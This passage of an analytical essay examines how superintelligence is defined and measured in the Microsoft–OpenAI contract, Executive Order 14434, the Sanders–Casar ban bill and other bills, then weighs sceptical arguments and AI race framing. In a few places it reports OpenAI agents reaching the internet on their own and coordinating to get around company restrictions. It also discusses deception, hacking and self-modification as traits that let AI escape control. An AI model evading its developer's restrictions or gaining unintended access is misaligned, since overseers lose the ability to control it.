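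Chojecki's test still comes closer to an operational definition than anything the companies have published. Once evaluators have agreed on the tasks, the families, the experts and a way to mark the answers, they should reach the same verdict. Chojecki requires them to keep the set of tasks fixed and publish the thresholds in advance, so that they can't adjust the test to suit the result. But two teams following those rules could sensibly group the same tasks into different families and disagree about whether the same machine is superintelligent.

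## Definitions in contracts, executive orders and bills

Few of the definitions that companies and lawmakers have written for contracts and criminal laws are any easier to apply than the ones in the companies' blog posts. Evaluators who disagree about whether a machine is superintelligent can each publish their own results, but a disagreement over a legal definition can cost somebody billions of dollars or send them to prison for twenty years.

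### The Microsoft–OpenAI contract

The best-known example is the AGI exclusion in Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 in return for rights to use its technology, but those rights excluded AGI. OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had built AGI. The definition in OpenAI's charter included no test for the board to apply and no way for Microsoft to contest its decision.

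In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had privately agreed in 2023 on a financial standard for AGI. Under that standard, OpenAI would reach AGI when it had developed systems that could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but it is a poor guide to it. Alphabet, which owns Google, made about $100 billion in 2024, largely from advertising, but nobody considered its search engine an AGI. Under this standard, a rival's price cuts could also delay AGI without changing OpenAI's models. The reported wording covers systems *capable* of generating the profits, so accountants could not have settled every case. If OpenAI had built a machine that could do any job and then given it away, the companies would have had to agree on how much it could have earned.

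OpenAI was paying Microsoft a share of its revenue, so it stood to gain from an early declaration of AGI and Microsoft from a late one. In October 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration OpenAI made. Verification would end the revenue share. It would also end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise expire in 2030. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032 whatever the panel decided.

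The announcement did not name the experts or explain how they would decide. A panel can settle a contract dispute because the parties have agreed to accept its decision. That doesn't make AGI measurable, since a second panel might reach the opposite conclusion about the same machine.

In April 2026 the companies changed the terms again. OpenAI's payments now continue until 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of how its technology progresses. This change replaced the most expensive consequence of the AGI definition with a date, which doesn't require an expert panel to verify. Although both companies had excellent lawyers and strong reasons to define AGI well, they seem to have found it easier to stop depending on the definition.

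### Executive Order 14434

Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), made President Trump's relabelling of AI official on 29 September 2026. It requires federal agencies, as far as the law permits, to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The old terms remain in existing statutes, regulations and contracts.

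Trump had told the United Nations a week earlier that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that Trump then asked his followers on social media to choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence, and that "super" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes. He posted two pages with his signature and those of six technology executives, including Amodei, who had avoided the word "superintelligence" when he described Anthropic's goal.

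The order borrows its definition from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act. According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the definition covers a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have given it. The system doesn't have to outperform people or other systems by any amount. A spam filter qualifies, because it predicts which messages its owner doesn't want.

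So far this matters mainly to people who have to read official documents. If a federal agency offers hospitals money for "SI tools", for example, a hospital's lawyer has to realise that the term includes the program the hospital already uses to predict which patients will miss appointments. State laws, industry standards and the hospital's own contracts will still call the same program AI. Dickey warns in *AI by any other name?* that organisations must now manage two vocabularies, which may refer to the same systems in some settings but not in every legal context.

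The definition may still change. The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose legislation with a federal definition of SI and any changes to the statutory definition of AI. No public sign of a proposal had appeared by early December, although Kratsios could have submitted one privately.

If the new definition is as broad as the current one, the word "super" adds nothing. If it requires machines to be better than people at something, and Congress substitutes it for the current definition, federal programmes for ordinary AI could lose their legal basis. Wiley expects the proposal to build on a speech in which Kratsios promoted American technology and opposed new international bodies that might constrain it, but those policy positions don't help determine which machines count as "super".

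### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Six days before Trump signed the order, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. An executive who violated it could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face the "corporate death penalty", losing its right to exist. The bill, S. 5493, has not become law.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar released when they announced the plan on 3 September, defines artificial superintelligence in two ways. An AI system qualifies if its capabilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or if it "can easily be modified" to reach that level. A system also qualifies if it could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity".

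The summary uses the word "match", and a machine that only matches people is an AGI, so the summary describes a ban on AGI under the name of superintelligence. It also doesn't specify which humans the machine must match. On a strict reading, the machine would have to match the best specialists, but a prosecutor could argue that matching an ordinary adult was enough.

Accounts of the bill as introduced make it sound somewhat stricter about what counts as superintelligence. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. A case could depend on the word "or". Suppose officials list 1,000 tasks in ten domains, and a machine beats people only in six small domains that contain 300 of the tasks. If meeting either condition is enough, its makers have committed a crime even though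 people still beat it on most of the tasks.

The provision about modification is sensible. OpenAI's models did far better at the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles after a change of settings let them keep their earlier reasoning. If a law considered only the worse setup, a company could avoid it by shipping its model with those settings. But "easily" is also a matter of degree. Changing two settings is easy, and six months of further training presumably isn't, but a week of training by a skilled team could be argued either way.

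### The precursor traits

The bill also bans systems with any one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which it defines as characteristics that could lead to superintelligence. These include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development and the ability to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the ability to deceive humans, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to modify the system's own functions.

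These traits are much easier to test than superintelligence. An evaluator can test whether a model can break into a computer, or measure how much faster researchers work with the model's help. *Don't Fear the Reaper* argues that an intelligence explosion needs only the narrow abilities involved in improving AI, which also fits this list.

Machines already have some of these traits, as Del Schlangen objected in the magazine Reason in November 2026, under the headline *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI for What Tomorrow's AI Might Do*. Schlangen points out that the bill's sponsors had said in their own press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. The bill would make it illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with either trait, even inside the company that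 made it.

The objection looks right as a reading of the bill's words "greatly accelerate". Schlangen cites an estimate by METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company was using AI in its research. A doubling seems enough to count as a great acceleration. A defender of the bill could answer that automating AI research means automating all of it, from choosing the question to checking the result, and that OpenAI's agents were still failing at more than half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks in October. But this answer doesn't address acceleration.

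Whether this counts against the bill is a separate question. Sanders and Casar do not seem to have published a reply, but they had made clear from the beginning that they were worried about existing systems. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) cites more than 1,000 OpenAI agents that reached the internet on their own in July and coordinated to get around the company's restrictions. Casar has said the bill would not pause all AI, and according to the summary, a new federal agency would supervise the *removal* of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that the sponsors expect companies to alter some existing models and keep them. Research ability would be hard to remove without damaging a model's ability in programming and mathematics, because a model that is good at those will be useful to AI researchers.

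Schlangen's point about punishment is harder to answer because the penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Models sometimes have abilities that the people who train them didn't expect, so an engineer who trained a new model knowing it might be good at deception would have reason to worry, even if the company had hoped it wouldn't be.

In November, Casar said that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would be an important priority for the next Congress. Asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to the existing bill. According to Schlangen, that bill uses the term once and never defines it. A skinny bill would need its own definition, including a limit on how much AI may help build AI.

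### Ability and danger

One half of Sanders and Casar's definition covers how well a machine performs compared with people, as Bostrom's definitions did, and the other covers what the machine could do to people, regardless of its test scores.

Definitions based on ability and definitions based on danger can easily classify the same AI in opposite ways. An AI that does most office jobs as well as a competent employee, but has no particular talent for hacking, biology or manipulation, may well be superintelligent by ability but clearly isn't by danger. Another AI might be able to break into almost any computer and design a lethal virus, but be unable to write a decent letter. It would match people at very few things, yet of the two, it is the one a government should worry about.

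Defining superintelligence by its danger has the advantage of covering what most supporters of a ban fear. Under such a definition, a machine that cured most diseases and threatened no one would remain legal. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, took this approach furthest. Its draft international treaty defines artificial superintelligence as AI whose cognitive performance is so far above human level that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

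Nobody can safely test that directly, so testers would have to infer it from abilities they can measure, such as hacking, deception and help with weapons. These are much the same as the precursor traits. The definition also depends on an AI's power as well as its intelligence, so whether an AI meets it can change with the world around it. If power companies and hospitals repaired all the flaws in their software, an AI that could have disabled them last year might no longer be able to, and it would stop being a superintelligence even though it hadn't changed.

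Another problem is that Sanders and Casar's summary gives "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" as a way of disempowering humanity. Overthrowing one government would be a catastrophe, but it would leave most of humanity with as much power as before. "Undermining" sets an even lower bar. Running a network of fake accounts doesn't require a superintelligence, but such a network would arguably undermine the government if it persuaded people that an election was rigged.

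Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced another American bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, S. 2938, a year before the Sanders bill. It defines superintelligence by both ability and danger. Under its definition, a superintelligence must be able to work by itself for long periods towards broad goals, match or exceed human performance in most domains or tasks, and have the potential to modify itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control. Because all three conditions must hold, neither the office worker nor the hacker would qualify.

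Little in S. 2938 depends on that definition, however. The bill would require companies to submit their most advanced systems to a testing programme at the Department of Energy or pay at least $1 million a day. Whether a company has this duty depends on how much computing power it used in training. Officials would use the results to advise Congress on whether AI might reach superintelligence, and to prepare options, including nationalisation, in case that seemed likely. Because the bill would not ban superintelligence, a vague definition does much less harm here than in the Sanders bill. A disagreement over the word could leave a company with a report it dislikes, but would not send anyone to prison.

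In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the bill aims to prevent the development of superintelligent systems in the UK and beyond. ControlAI is concerned about human extinction, which is a danger rather than a level of ability. Private members' bills like this one very rarely become law because Parliament gives them little time.

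The most demanding definition in these political documents comes from a petition. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on AI risk, published its *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. The statement called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. Its introduction describes systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The Sanders bill would ban a machine that merely matched people, which the statement would not cover, so someone who supports both might wrongly believe they have the same target.

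### One model under every definition

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released to the public in November 2026, shows how much these definitions differ. On the day Sanders announced the ban, OpenAI released an earlier Astra model that its president, Greg Brockman, said could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Brockman presumably meant this as praise, but under a law that banned AI for matching human performance, he would have come close to admitting that the model was illegal.

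The verdicts below are judgements from public evidence. No court or panel has ruled on any of them.

| Document | Standard | Does GPT-6.2 Astra meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI contract, 2023 | Can generate about $100 billion in profit | Not shown |
| Microsoft–OpenAI contract, 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and a panel agrees | No known declaration |
| Executive Order 14434 | Makes predictions, recommendations or decisions | Yes |
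| Sanders and Casar's summary, ability | Matches humans across a broad range of tasks | Probably |
| Sanders and Casar's summary, danger | Could disempower humanity | Probably not |
| S. 5493, precursor traits | Has any one of six | Almost certainly |
| S. 2938 | Long autonomy, human-level ability in most domains, and potential to escape control by modifying itself | Doubtful |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Far better than all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks | No |
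| Draft treaty | Could destroy humanity | Probably not |

Current models most clearly meet the definition in Executive Order 14434, but so does a spam filter. They fall furthest short of the *Statement on Superintelligence*, whose standard covers "essentially all" tasks. METR found in November that models were still worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and a few weaknesses of that kind are enough to fail that standard.

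Whether GPT-6.2 Astra meets the ability criterion in the Sanders summary is the least certain of these judgments. It can write programs, solve unfamiliar puzzles and answer questions in most academic subjects at least as well as most people who try, which seems like a broad range. But it could easily fall short if the comparison is with the best specialists, or if the tasks include keeping an office running for a month. Two honest experts could disagree in court, and whether the defendant went to prison would depend on which one the jury believed.

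The precursor traits give a firmer answer because a model needs only one of them. A defence lawyer would have to show that the model has none of the traits on the list, which include the ability to greatly accelerate AI research, to hack and to deceive people. OpenAI would find this difficult because it publishes figures on how much its models help its researchers.

### Why laws often regulate something else

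Lawmakers who want a rule that companies can follow tend to base it on something countable, usually the computing power used to train a model. Stan reports that the Sanders bill, for example, would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations (single additions or multiplications) until the new department has its staff and rules.

Engineers can estimate the total before they start. For today's language models, a common approximation is

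operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where the parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and the tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve it. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the limit. With 20 trillion tokens it would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ and be over it.

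This timing matters for a ban on development because nobody can test a machine's ability until somebody has built it, and by then the developer has already broken the law. With a compute limit, like the one Altman and his colleagues suggested in 2023, the developer can tell in advance whether a system would be banned.

But a fixed limit on training operations is a poor measure of ability, and it gets worse as algorithms improve. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which came out in 2023. The Sanders pause would therefore apply to a new model trained with that many operations even if it were no better than GPT-4, which is not considered a superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithms become three times more efficient each year. If that continues, a developer could match a model that took 10²⁵ operations with about 1.1 × 10²⁴ two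 years later, well below the limit. The limit also doesn't account for improvements made after training, such as better tools or more computing time per answer.

Governments can make a proxy less crude. The European Union's AI Act uses the same figure of 10²⁵ operations, but only to presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, which a company can try to rebut. S. 2938 would require officials to update their recommendations every year and account for improvements in algorithms. Governments can also test for a single danger. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes Executive Order 14409, which calls for classified tests to determine whether a model's cyber abilities make it a "covered frontier model". These tests are closer than a count of operations to what worries the government, but their secrecy prevents outsiders from checking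 the verdict.

Some laws also consider a developer's size. California's SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The revenue test spares universities and small companies the cost of compliance and is easy to apply using tax records, but it doesn't measure what a model can do. Safe Superintelligence Inc., for example, plans to sell nothing until it has built a superintelligence. If it keeps to that plan, it could build one before its revenue is high enough for those duties to apply.

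## The argument that superintelligence cannot be measured

Some critics think the problem with measuring superintelligence lies in the concept, so better tests would not help. Most of them write about AGI, but their points apply at least as well to superintelligence, which people usually define by similar tasks and a higher standard. Put together, the points make this argument:

1. A term has a measurable meaning only if some procedure settles when it applies.
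2. No set of tasks is privileged, so nobody can say which tasks the procedure should use.
3. Ability is uneven, so nobody can rank all systems on one line.
4. Above human level there is no yardstick.

Therefore, "superintelligence" has no measurable meaning. *The super is in the equipment not the intelligence* goes further and concludes that the term "does no coherent explanatory work".

### Whether a word needs a procedure

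Aguilera Briones (2026) makes the best case for the first premise in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, arguing that AI researchers never established a rule for turning results into verdicts. When a research team claimed in 2023 to have seen "sparks" of AGI in a new model, its critics largely agreed about what the model had done but disputed whether it counted as general intelligence.

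To show how much depends on the missing rule, Aguilera Briones used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test one claim against several kinds of definition. The claim was that AI was already AGI because it outperformed a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Definitions based on task performance could support it. DeepMind's levels placed the systems at the lowest level, "Emerging". The claim failed under a definition modelled on human psychological tests because the systems were very poor at storing long-term memories, and under a definition based on learning because the best entry in the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition solved only 24% of the puzzles. Economic definitions could not settle the claim without evidence that AI was replacing workers.

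The last of these verdicts is already out of date because the winning score has risen to 91.25%. New evidence can therefore change the verdict under a given definition, but it doesn't determine which definition to use.

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, gives the first premise a mathematical form by arguing that no computable procedure could certify AGI correctly in every case. The argument uses a theorem that rules out such a procedure for almost any interesting property of what programs do. By the same theorem, no procedure can determine for every possible payroll program whether it always pays people correctly. Companies still test their payroll software and accept a small risk of error, and AI evaluators can do the same.

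The better reply is that vague words can have clear cases. *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that computers didn't reach human-level chess on an exact day, but had clearly reached it by the time they could easily beat the world champion. A procedure that settles the clear cases gives a word some measurable meaning, even if it leaves borderline cases open.

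How many borderline cases people can tolerate depends on what they want the word for. Aguilera Briones wants definitions that can settle public disputes, and grants that definitions for other purposes have different requirements. A forecaster mainly needs something that follows a measurable trend. A government that wants an early warning can accept some false alarms. A judge has to reach a verdict even in a borderline case.

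Procedures are also easy to invent. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) proposes a formula and answers the charge that it merely redefines the word by saying that, even if intelligence does not exist in nature, the formula "still measures a real physical quantity". That is also true of procedures that have nothing to do with intelligence, such as weighing someone. It is harder to give critics a reason to accept one procedure over another, and that depends largely on the tasks.

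### Whether any list of tasks is privileged

People tend to think of their own abilities as general because they rarely notice what they can't do. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that, compared with the best computers, people in general are bad at chess, and that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest player ever, is just much less bad than the rest. The paper also argues that evolution made humans specialists in surviving in the physical world, so there is no special reason to treat a list of human tasks as representative of intelligence.

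A list of all possible tasks doesn't work either. According to the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which Goldfeder and colleagues cite, all learning methods do equally well on average across all possible problems, if each problem has equal weight. Suppose a machine sees the sequence 1, 1, 1, 1 and has to guess whether the next digit is 1 or 0. Among all possible sequences that begin this way, half continue with 1 and half with 0, so neither guess is better. Learning helps only if some sequences are more likely than others.

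Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They think the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny share of possible problems. That is true, but it does little to weaken the idea of superintelligence, because nobody who fears or wants such a machine needs it to succeed in worlds where experience is useless. Bostrom's definition covers only "domains of interest", although somebody still has to decide which domains those are.

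*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, by the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), explains why that decision is a problem. Someone could sort all cognitive tasks into types, decide how much each type counts, and calculate that a system has an intelligence of 3.56, but someone else could always build a model that was about as plausible and gave a very different result. The Legg-Hutter score has the same weakness because it depends on the choice of reference machine.

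However, a machine that is better at every task comes out ahead however much each task counts. The scores below are invented.

| | Proving theorems | Diagnosis | Running an office | Average, equal weights | Average, office counts for 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best humans | 60 | 70 | 80 | 70 | 74 |
| System A | 95 | 85 | 40 | 73 | 60 |
| System B | 96 | 90 | 85 | 90 | 88 |

System A beats the best humans if the three tasks count equally and loses if running an office counts for most of the total, so reasonable people could disagree forever about whether it is better. No choice of weights puts the humans ahead of System B, so the same disagreement couldn't arise there.

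One of Majumdar's results supports this reply, although Majumdar uses it to argue the opposite. For a finite list of tasks, the lowest average a system can get under any weighting is its score on its worst task. The same is true of a machine's lead over humans, so a machine that leads on every task leads under every weighting.

A real machine would probably do worse than people at something, but it could still be clearly ahead overall. Suppose it leads by 40 points on each of nine tasks and trails by 10 on the tenth. Humans would come out ahead only if the tenth task had more than 80% of the total weight, which would be hard to defend unless that task were extraordinarily important.

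Majumdar also claims that arbitrarily small changes to the mix of tasks can overturn a finding that a system is general. The proof doesn't show this for a system that passes by a clear margin. If the standard allows failure on 5% of tasks and the system fails on 1%, overturning the finding requires shifting about four percentage points of the weight onto tasks the system fails.

The second premise is therefore true, but it matters less as a machine's lead broadens. Evaluators still need a list long and varied enough that critics can't name an important kind of work missing from it.

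### Whether uneven ability prevents a ranking

Current AI is more like System A than System B. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call its pattern of abilities "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman performance with surprising errors that few people would make. They argue that anyone who graphs an intelligence explosion assumes all intelligences can be ranked on the vertical axis. If they can't, the curve may show exponential growth in something other than intelligence.

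Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that general intelligence is a single thing even in people. Seeing where objects are in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, yet there is no obvious reason to group it with solving verbal puzzles. IQ tests may work for people because those who are good at puzzles tend to have other abilities too. A language model with a high IQ score may lack those other abilities, so its score is much less informative. They also don't think one ridiculous mistake shows that a system is unintelligent, since every intelligent system has blind spots.

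Jaegle and a colleague (2022) argue that even a single ability belongs to an agent together with its surroundings, such as its tools and language, and may disappear when those surroundings change. GPT-6.2 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 fit this view, since the model did much better when the setup preserved its earlier reasoning.

The main statistical reply is that scores on different tests tend to rise and fall together. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes two extreme assumptions. Under one, every benchmark measures a separate ability, so a model's mathematics score does not help predict how well it follows instructions. Under the other, all benchmarks measure one general ability, and the remaining differences are noise. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found results much closer to the second, with a single factor accounting for 79.4% of the variation in scores. In random data, the largest factor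 would have been less than a fifth of that size 95% of the time.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index assumes a common factor of this kind. It combines benchmarks in coding, mathematics, writing, general knowledge and work as an agent. *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains that Epoch estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark at the same time, using a method that psychologists developed for exams. In a simple form of the method,

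expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A computer looks for the values that best fit all the known scores, which makes it possible to compare two models that took different tests.

Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These scores don't compare either model with people, although they look like IQs. The index seems to capture something stable, because *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) found a correlation of 0.95 between it and a measure built from different benchmarks, across 118 model versions.

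These results are good evidence that people can roughly rank AI models against one another. They are weak evidence that people and AI models belong on the same line. Suppose System A has two successors, and that each is a little better than the last at all three tasks:

| | Proving theorems | Diagnosis | Running an office |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 95 | 85 | 40 |
| First successor | 97 | 88 | 45 |
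| Second successor | 99 | 92 | 50 |
| Best humans | 60 | 70 | 80 |

The three systems rank in the same order on every task, and a statistician would find a very strong common factor in their scores. But whether the last system is more intelligent than the best humans still depends on how much weight we give to running an office. Companies tend to give newer models more computing power and better training. This improves many abilities at once and could produce a common factor without making the models' abilities resemble ours.

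The third premise is therefore too strong as a general claim. Even when abilities are uneven, people can rank a machine that is ahead at everything, and they can rank most AI models against each other. But uneven ability makes any ranking of today's best models against people controversial, and that is the comparison that matters for superintelligence.

### Whether there is a yardstick above human level

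A measure can keep rising long after it stops tracking intelligence. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) considers what would happen to METR's time horizons if evaluators could create endlessly long tasks and find immortal people to do them. Horizons might then reach infinity, but this would only mean that accuracy was approaching 100% on a fairly narrow range of cognitive tasks. A spelling checker that never made a mistake would have an infinite horizon at checking spelling, because it could check a manuscript of any length, even though it could do nothing else.

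This is a good reason not to read too much into one number, but evaluators have other ways to measure performance above human level. Chess programs can play each other, and the proof checker Lean can verify a proof that no person could have found. Evaluators can also give the humans an advantage and measure how large it must be for them to win. A machine that beats an expert who has ten times as long is further ahead than one that wins only on equal terms. The imagined contest against tens of thousands of experts who have ten years extends this idea. The method works as long as extra people or time improve the human result. If people could not solve a problem in any amount of time, the contest shows that the machine is ahead but not by how much.

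Another approach is to measure learning instead of skill. François Chollet, who created the first ARC-AGI benchmark, argued in 2019 that intelligence is "skill-acquisition efficiency". His measure accounts for what a system already knew, how much experience it had, and how different the new tasks are from the old ones. If two people start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at the piano, one after 300 hours of practice and the other after 3,000, they would score equally on a test of their playing, but the first would score higher on Chollet's measure. A machine would get little credit for a skill that its makers had programmed in.

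Goldfeder and colleagues use a similar idea to propose replacing AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", a system that could learn to exceed humans at any task they can do and could also learn useful tasks beyond human ability. They would measure it by how fast it acquires new skills, and unlike Chollet, they don't want human performance to be the main benchmark. Learning speed can be measured in natural units, such as hours or practice games, which work just as well above human level. If one machine needs 100 games to reach a certain standard and another needs ten, the second learns ten times as fast, measured in games, even if no human could reach that standard.

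Measuring speed is an improvement, but it brings back the problem of choosing tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues' definition covers any task that humans can do, as well as tasks outside the human domain that have "utility", a term they leave others to debate. They criticise OpenAI's definition of AGI because testing it would require an ever-growing set of tasks, but verifying that a system met their own definition would raise much the same problem. Measuring speed avoids this only if evaluators accept testing a sample of tasks and estimating the rest.

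Learning tests can saturate too. Every solvable level of ARC-AGI-3 has a shortest solution, and two systems that found it on the first attempt would tie, even if one could learn far harder games. Aguilera Briones also warns that a test built from one kind of puzzle may measure a talent for that kind of puzzle.

So the fourth premise is false for games, formal proofs and some kinds of learning. It is much closer to the truth for philosophy and policy advice, where evaluators usually have to rely on human judgement.

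### Having no sharp threshold and having no meaning

A commentary in the Taipei Times (2025) argues that there is no such thing as AGI, and that if there were, it would not be "a sharp threshold we cross". The second claim doesn't support the first. People mature gradually, and the law sets adulthood at eighteen because it needs a cutoff, but there is still a real difference between a child of five and an adult of forty.

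"Superintelligence" works similarly. If a machine beat the best specialists at every task on every plausible list, even when the specialists had far more time, hardly anyone would deny that it was superintelligent. A pocket calculator clearly isn't. The word therefore has some measurable meaning, and the sceptical conclusion is false as stated. But today's best models fall between those cases. They can find proofs that mathematicians had failed to find for over a century, but they are still worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The sceptics are right that no measurement will settle whether such models are superintelligent until people agree on which tasks count and how far ahead a model must be.

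The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, would rather people stopped thinking in terms of a threshold. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their complaint that the "slippery concepts" of intelligence and superintelligence have "clouded our ability to reason clearly". Their follow-up essay, *AGI is not a milestone* (AI as Normal Technology), contrasts AGI with the first nuclear weapons. An explosion left no doubt that the Manhattan Project had succeeded, and the bomb affected the world immediately. They expect AGI to arrive without such a clear sign and to have no immediate effect, because businesses take decades to reorganise around a new technology. They think nobody would need to do anything differently if a company announced that it had built AGI.

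Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability (how well a system solves specified tasks) from power (its ability to change the world around it). They argue that people decide how much power to give an AI. For example, even a brilliant system could not fully replace a medical researcher unless people let it run large experiments on patients, which Narayanan and Kapoor think people should refuse to do. On this view, no score could show that humanity was about to lose control, because control depends on what people allow the system to do.

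The distinction between capability and power is useful, but it does not hold for some abilities. A system that is good at hacking can gain access that nobody meant to give it, as OpenAI's agents did when they reached the internet in July 2026. A system that is good at deceiving people may persuade them to give it more access. These abilities can turn capability into power, so they should have separate tests.

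Evaluators can run such tests, including tests for the precursor traits in the Sanders bill, without using the word "superintelligence". Narayanan and Kapoor want early warning systems for recursive self-improvement, and point out that definitions of AGI don't capture it, since a system might be an AGI but far from improving itself, or the reverse. Testing for specific dangers is probably the most useful reply to the sceptical argument, because it would work even if all four premises were true. But evaluators have to think of a danger before they can test for it, and a broadly capable system might pose one they had missed.

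James O'Sullivan argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, published in December 2025, that the word "superintelligence" remains popular because it serves the people who build AI. He says that when executives warn of a godlike machine, they present themselves as humanity's guardians and draw attention away from existing harms, such as software that monitors warehouse workers and the trauma of people who moderate violent content. He also objects to treating intelligence as an abstract quantity on which machines can outrank people, and prefers to see it as bound to particular bodies and communities.

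O'Sullivan's argument is about how people use the word, and he says it doesn't depend on whether superintelligence ever arrives. It therefore isn't evidence that the word is meaningless. Governments have used "national security" to excuse many things, but the term still refers to real threats, such as invasion. The word also doesn't always help AI companies, since Sanders and Casar used it in a bill that could send company executives to prison. But its vagueness gives some support to O'Sullivan's suspicion. An executive who announces that superintelligence is close can attract money and staff immediately, and without an agreed test, critics will find it hard to show that the announcement was wrong.

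## What makes a race, and whether this is one

The claim that superintelligence is close becomes more urgent if a rival might build it first. Executives, presidents and journalists often describe AI development as a race, but they seldom explain what makes it one.

A race has rivals who are trying to win, a finish line they share, a prize for arriving first, and a penalty for slowing down. Two drug companies trying to patent the same molecule are in a race. Teaching all children to read isn't a race between two countries, even if one is far ahead, because neither loses anything when the other succeeds.

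### Companies and countries

The AI companies are rivals for the same customers, researchers and chips. A company that holds back a model for six months has to sell an older one against its competitors' newer ones. That disadvantage does not always deter companies from slowing down. In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks.

The prize for coming first is less certain. If the first company to automate AI research can use that automation to improve its models faster than anyone else, its lead will grow and the others may never catch up. But if rivals can copy each advance within months, coming first is worth a few months of extra sales. The finish line is the weakest part of the comparison to a race, because no two companies have published the same definition of superintelligence.

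People disagree about what kind of contest the United States and China are in. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* says national security circles usually see it as a sprint to be the first country with artificial general intelligence, and proposes treating it instead as a marathon to spread AI through the economy. Michael Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, points out that who leads may depend on how one defines the competition. David Sacks, as White House AI adviser, said winning meant the world running on American technology instead of China's.

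These definitions can imply opposite policies. Selling advanced chips to China helps the main rival if the race is to reach superintelligence first, but counts as a success if the race is to spread American technology. The US government has repeatedly loosened its export controls, and now allows Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, take this as a sign that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were racing to superintelligence, even if its speeches suggest otherwise.

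### Why racers cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of such a race. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That team succeeds with probability s. Otherwise there is a disaster, which is equally bad for everyone.

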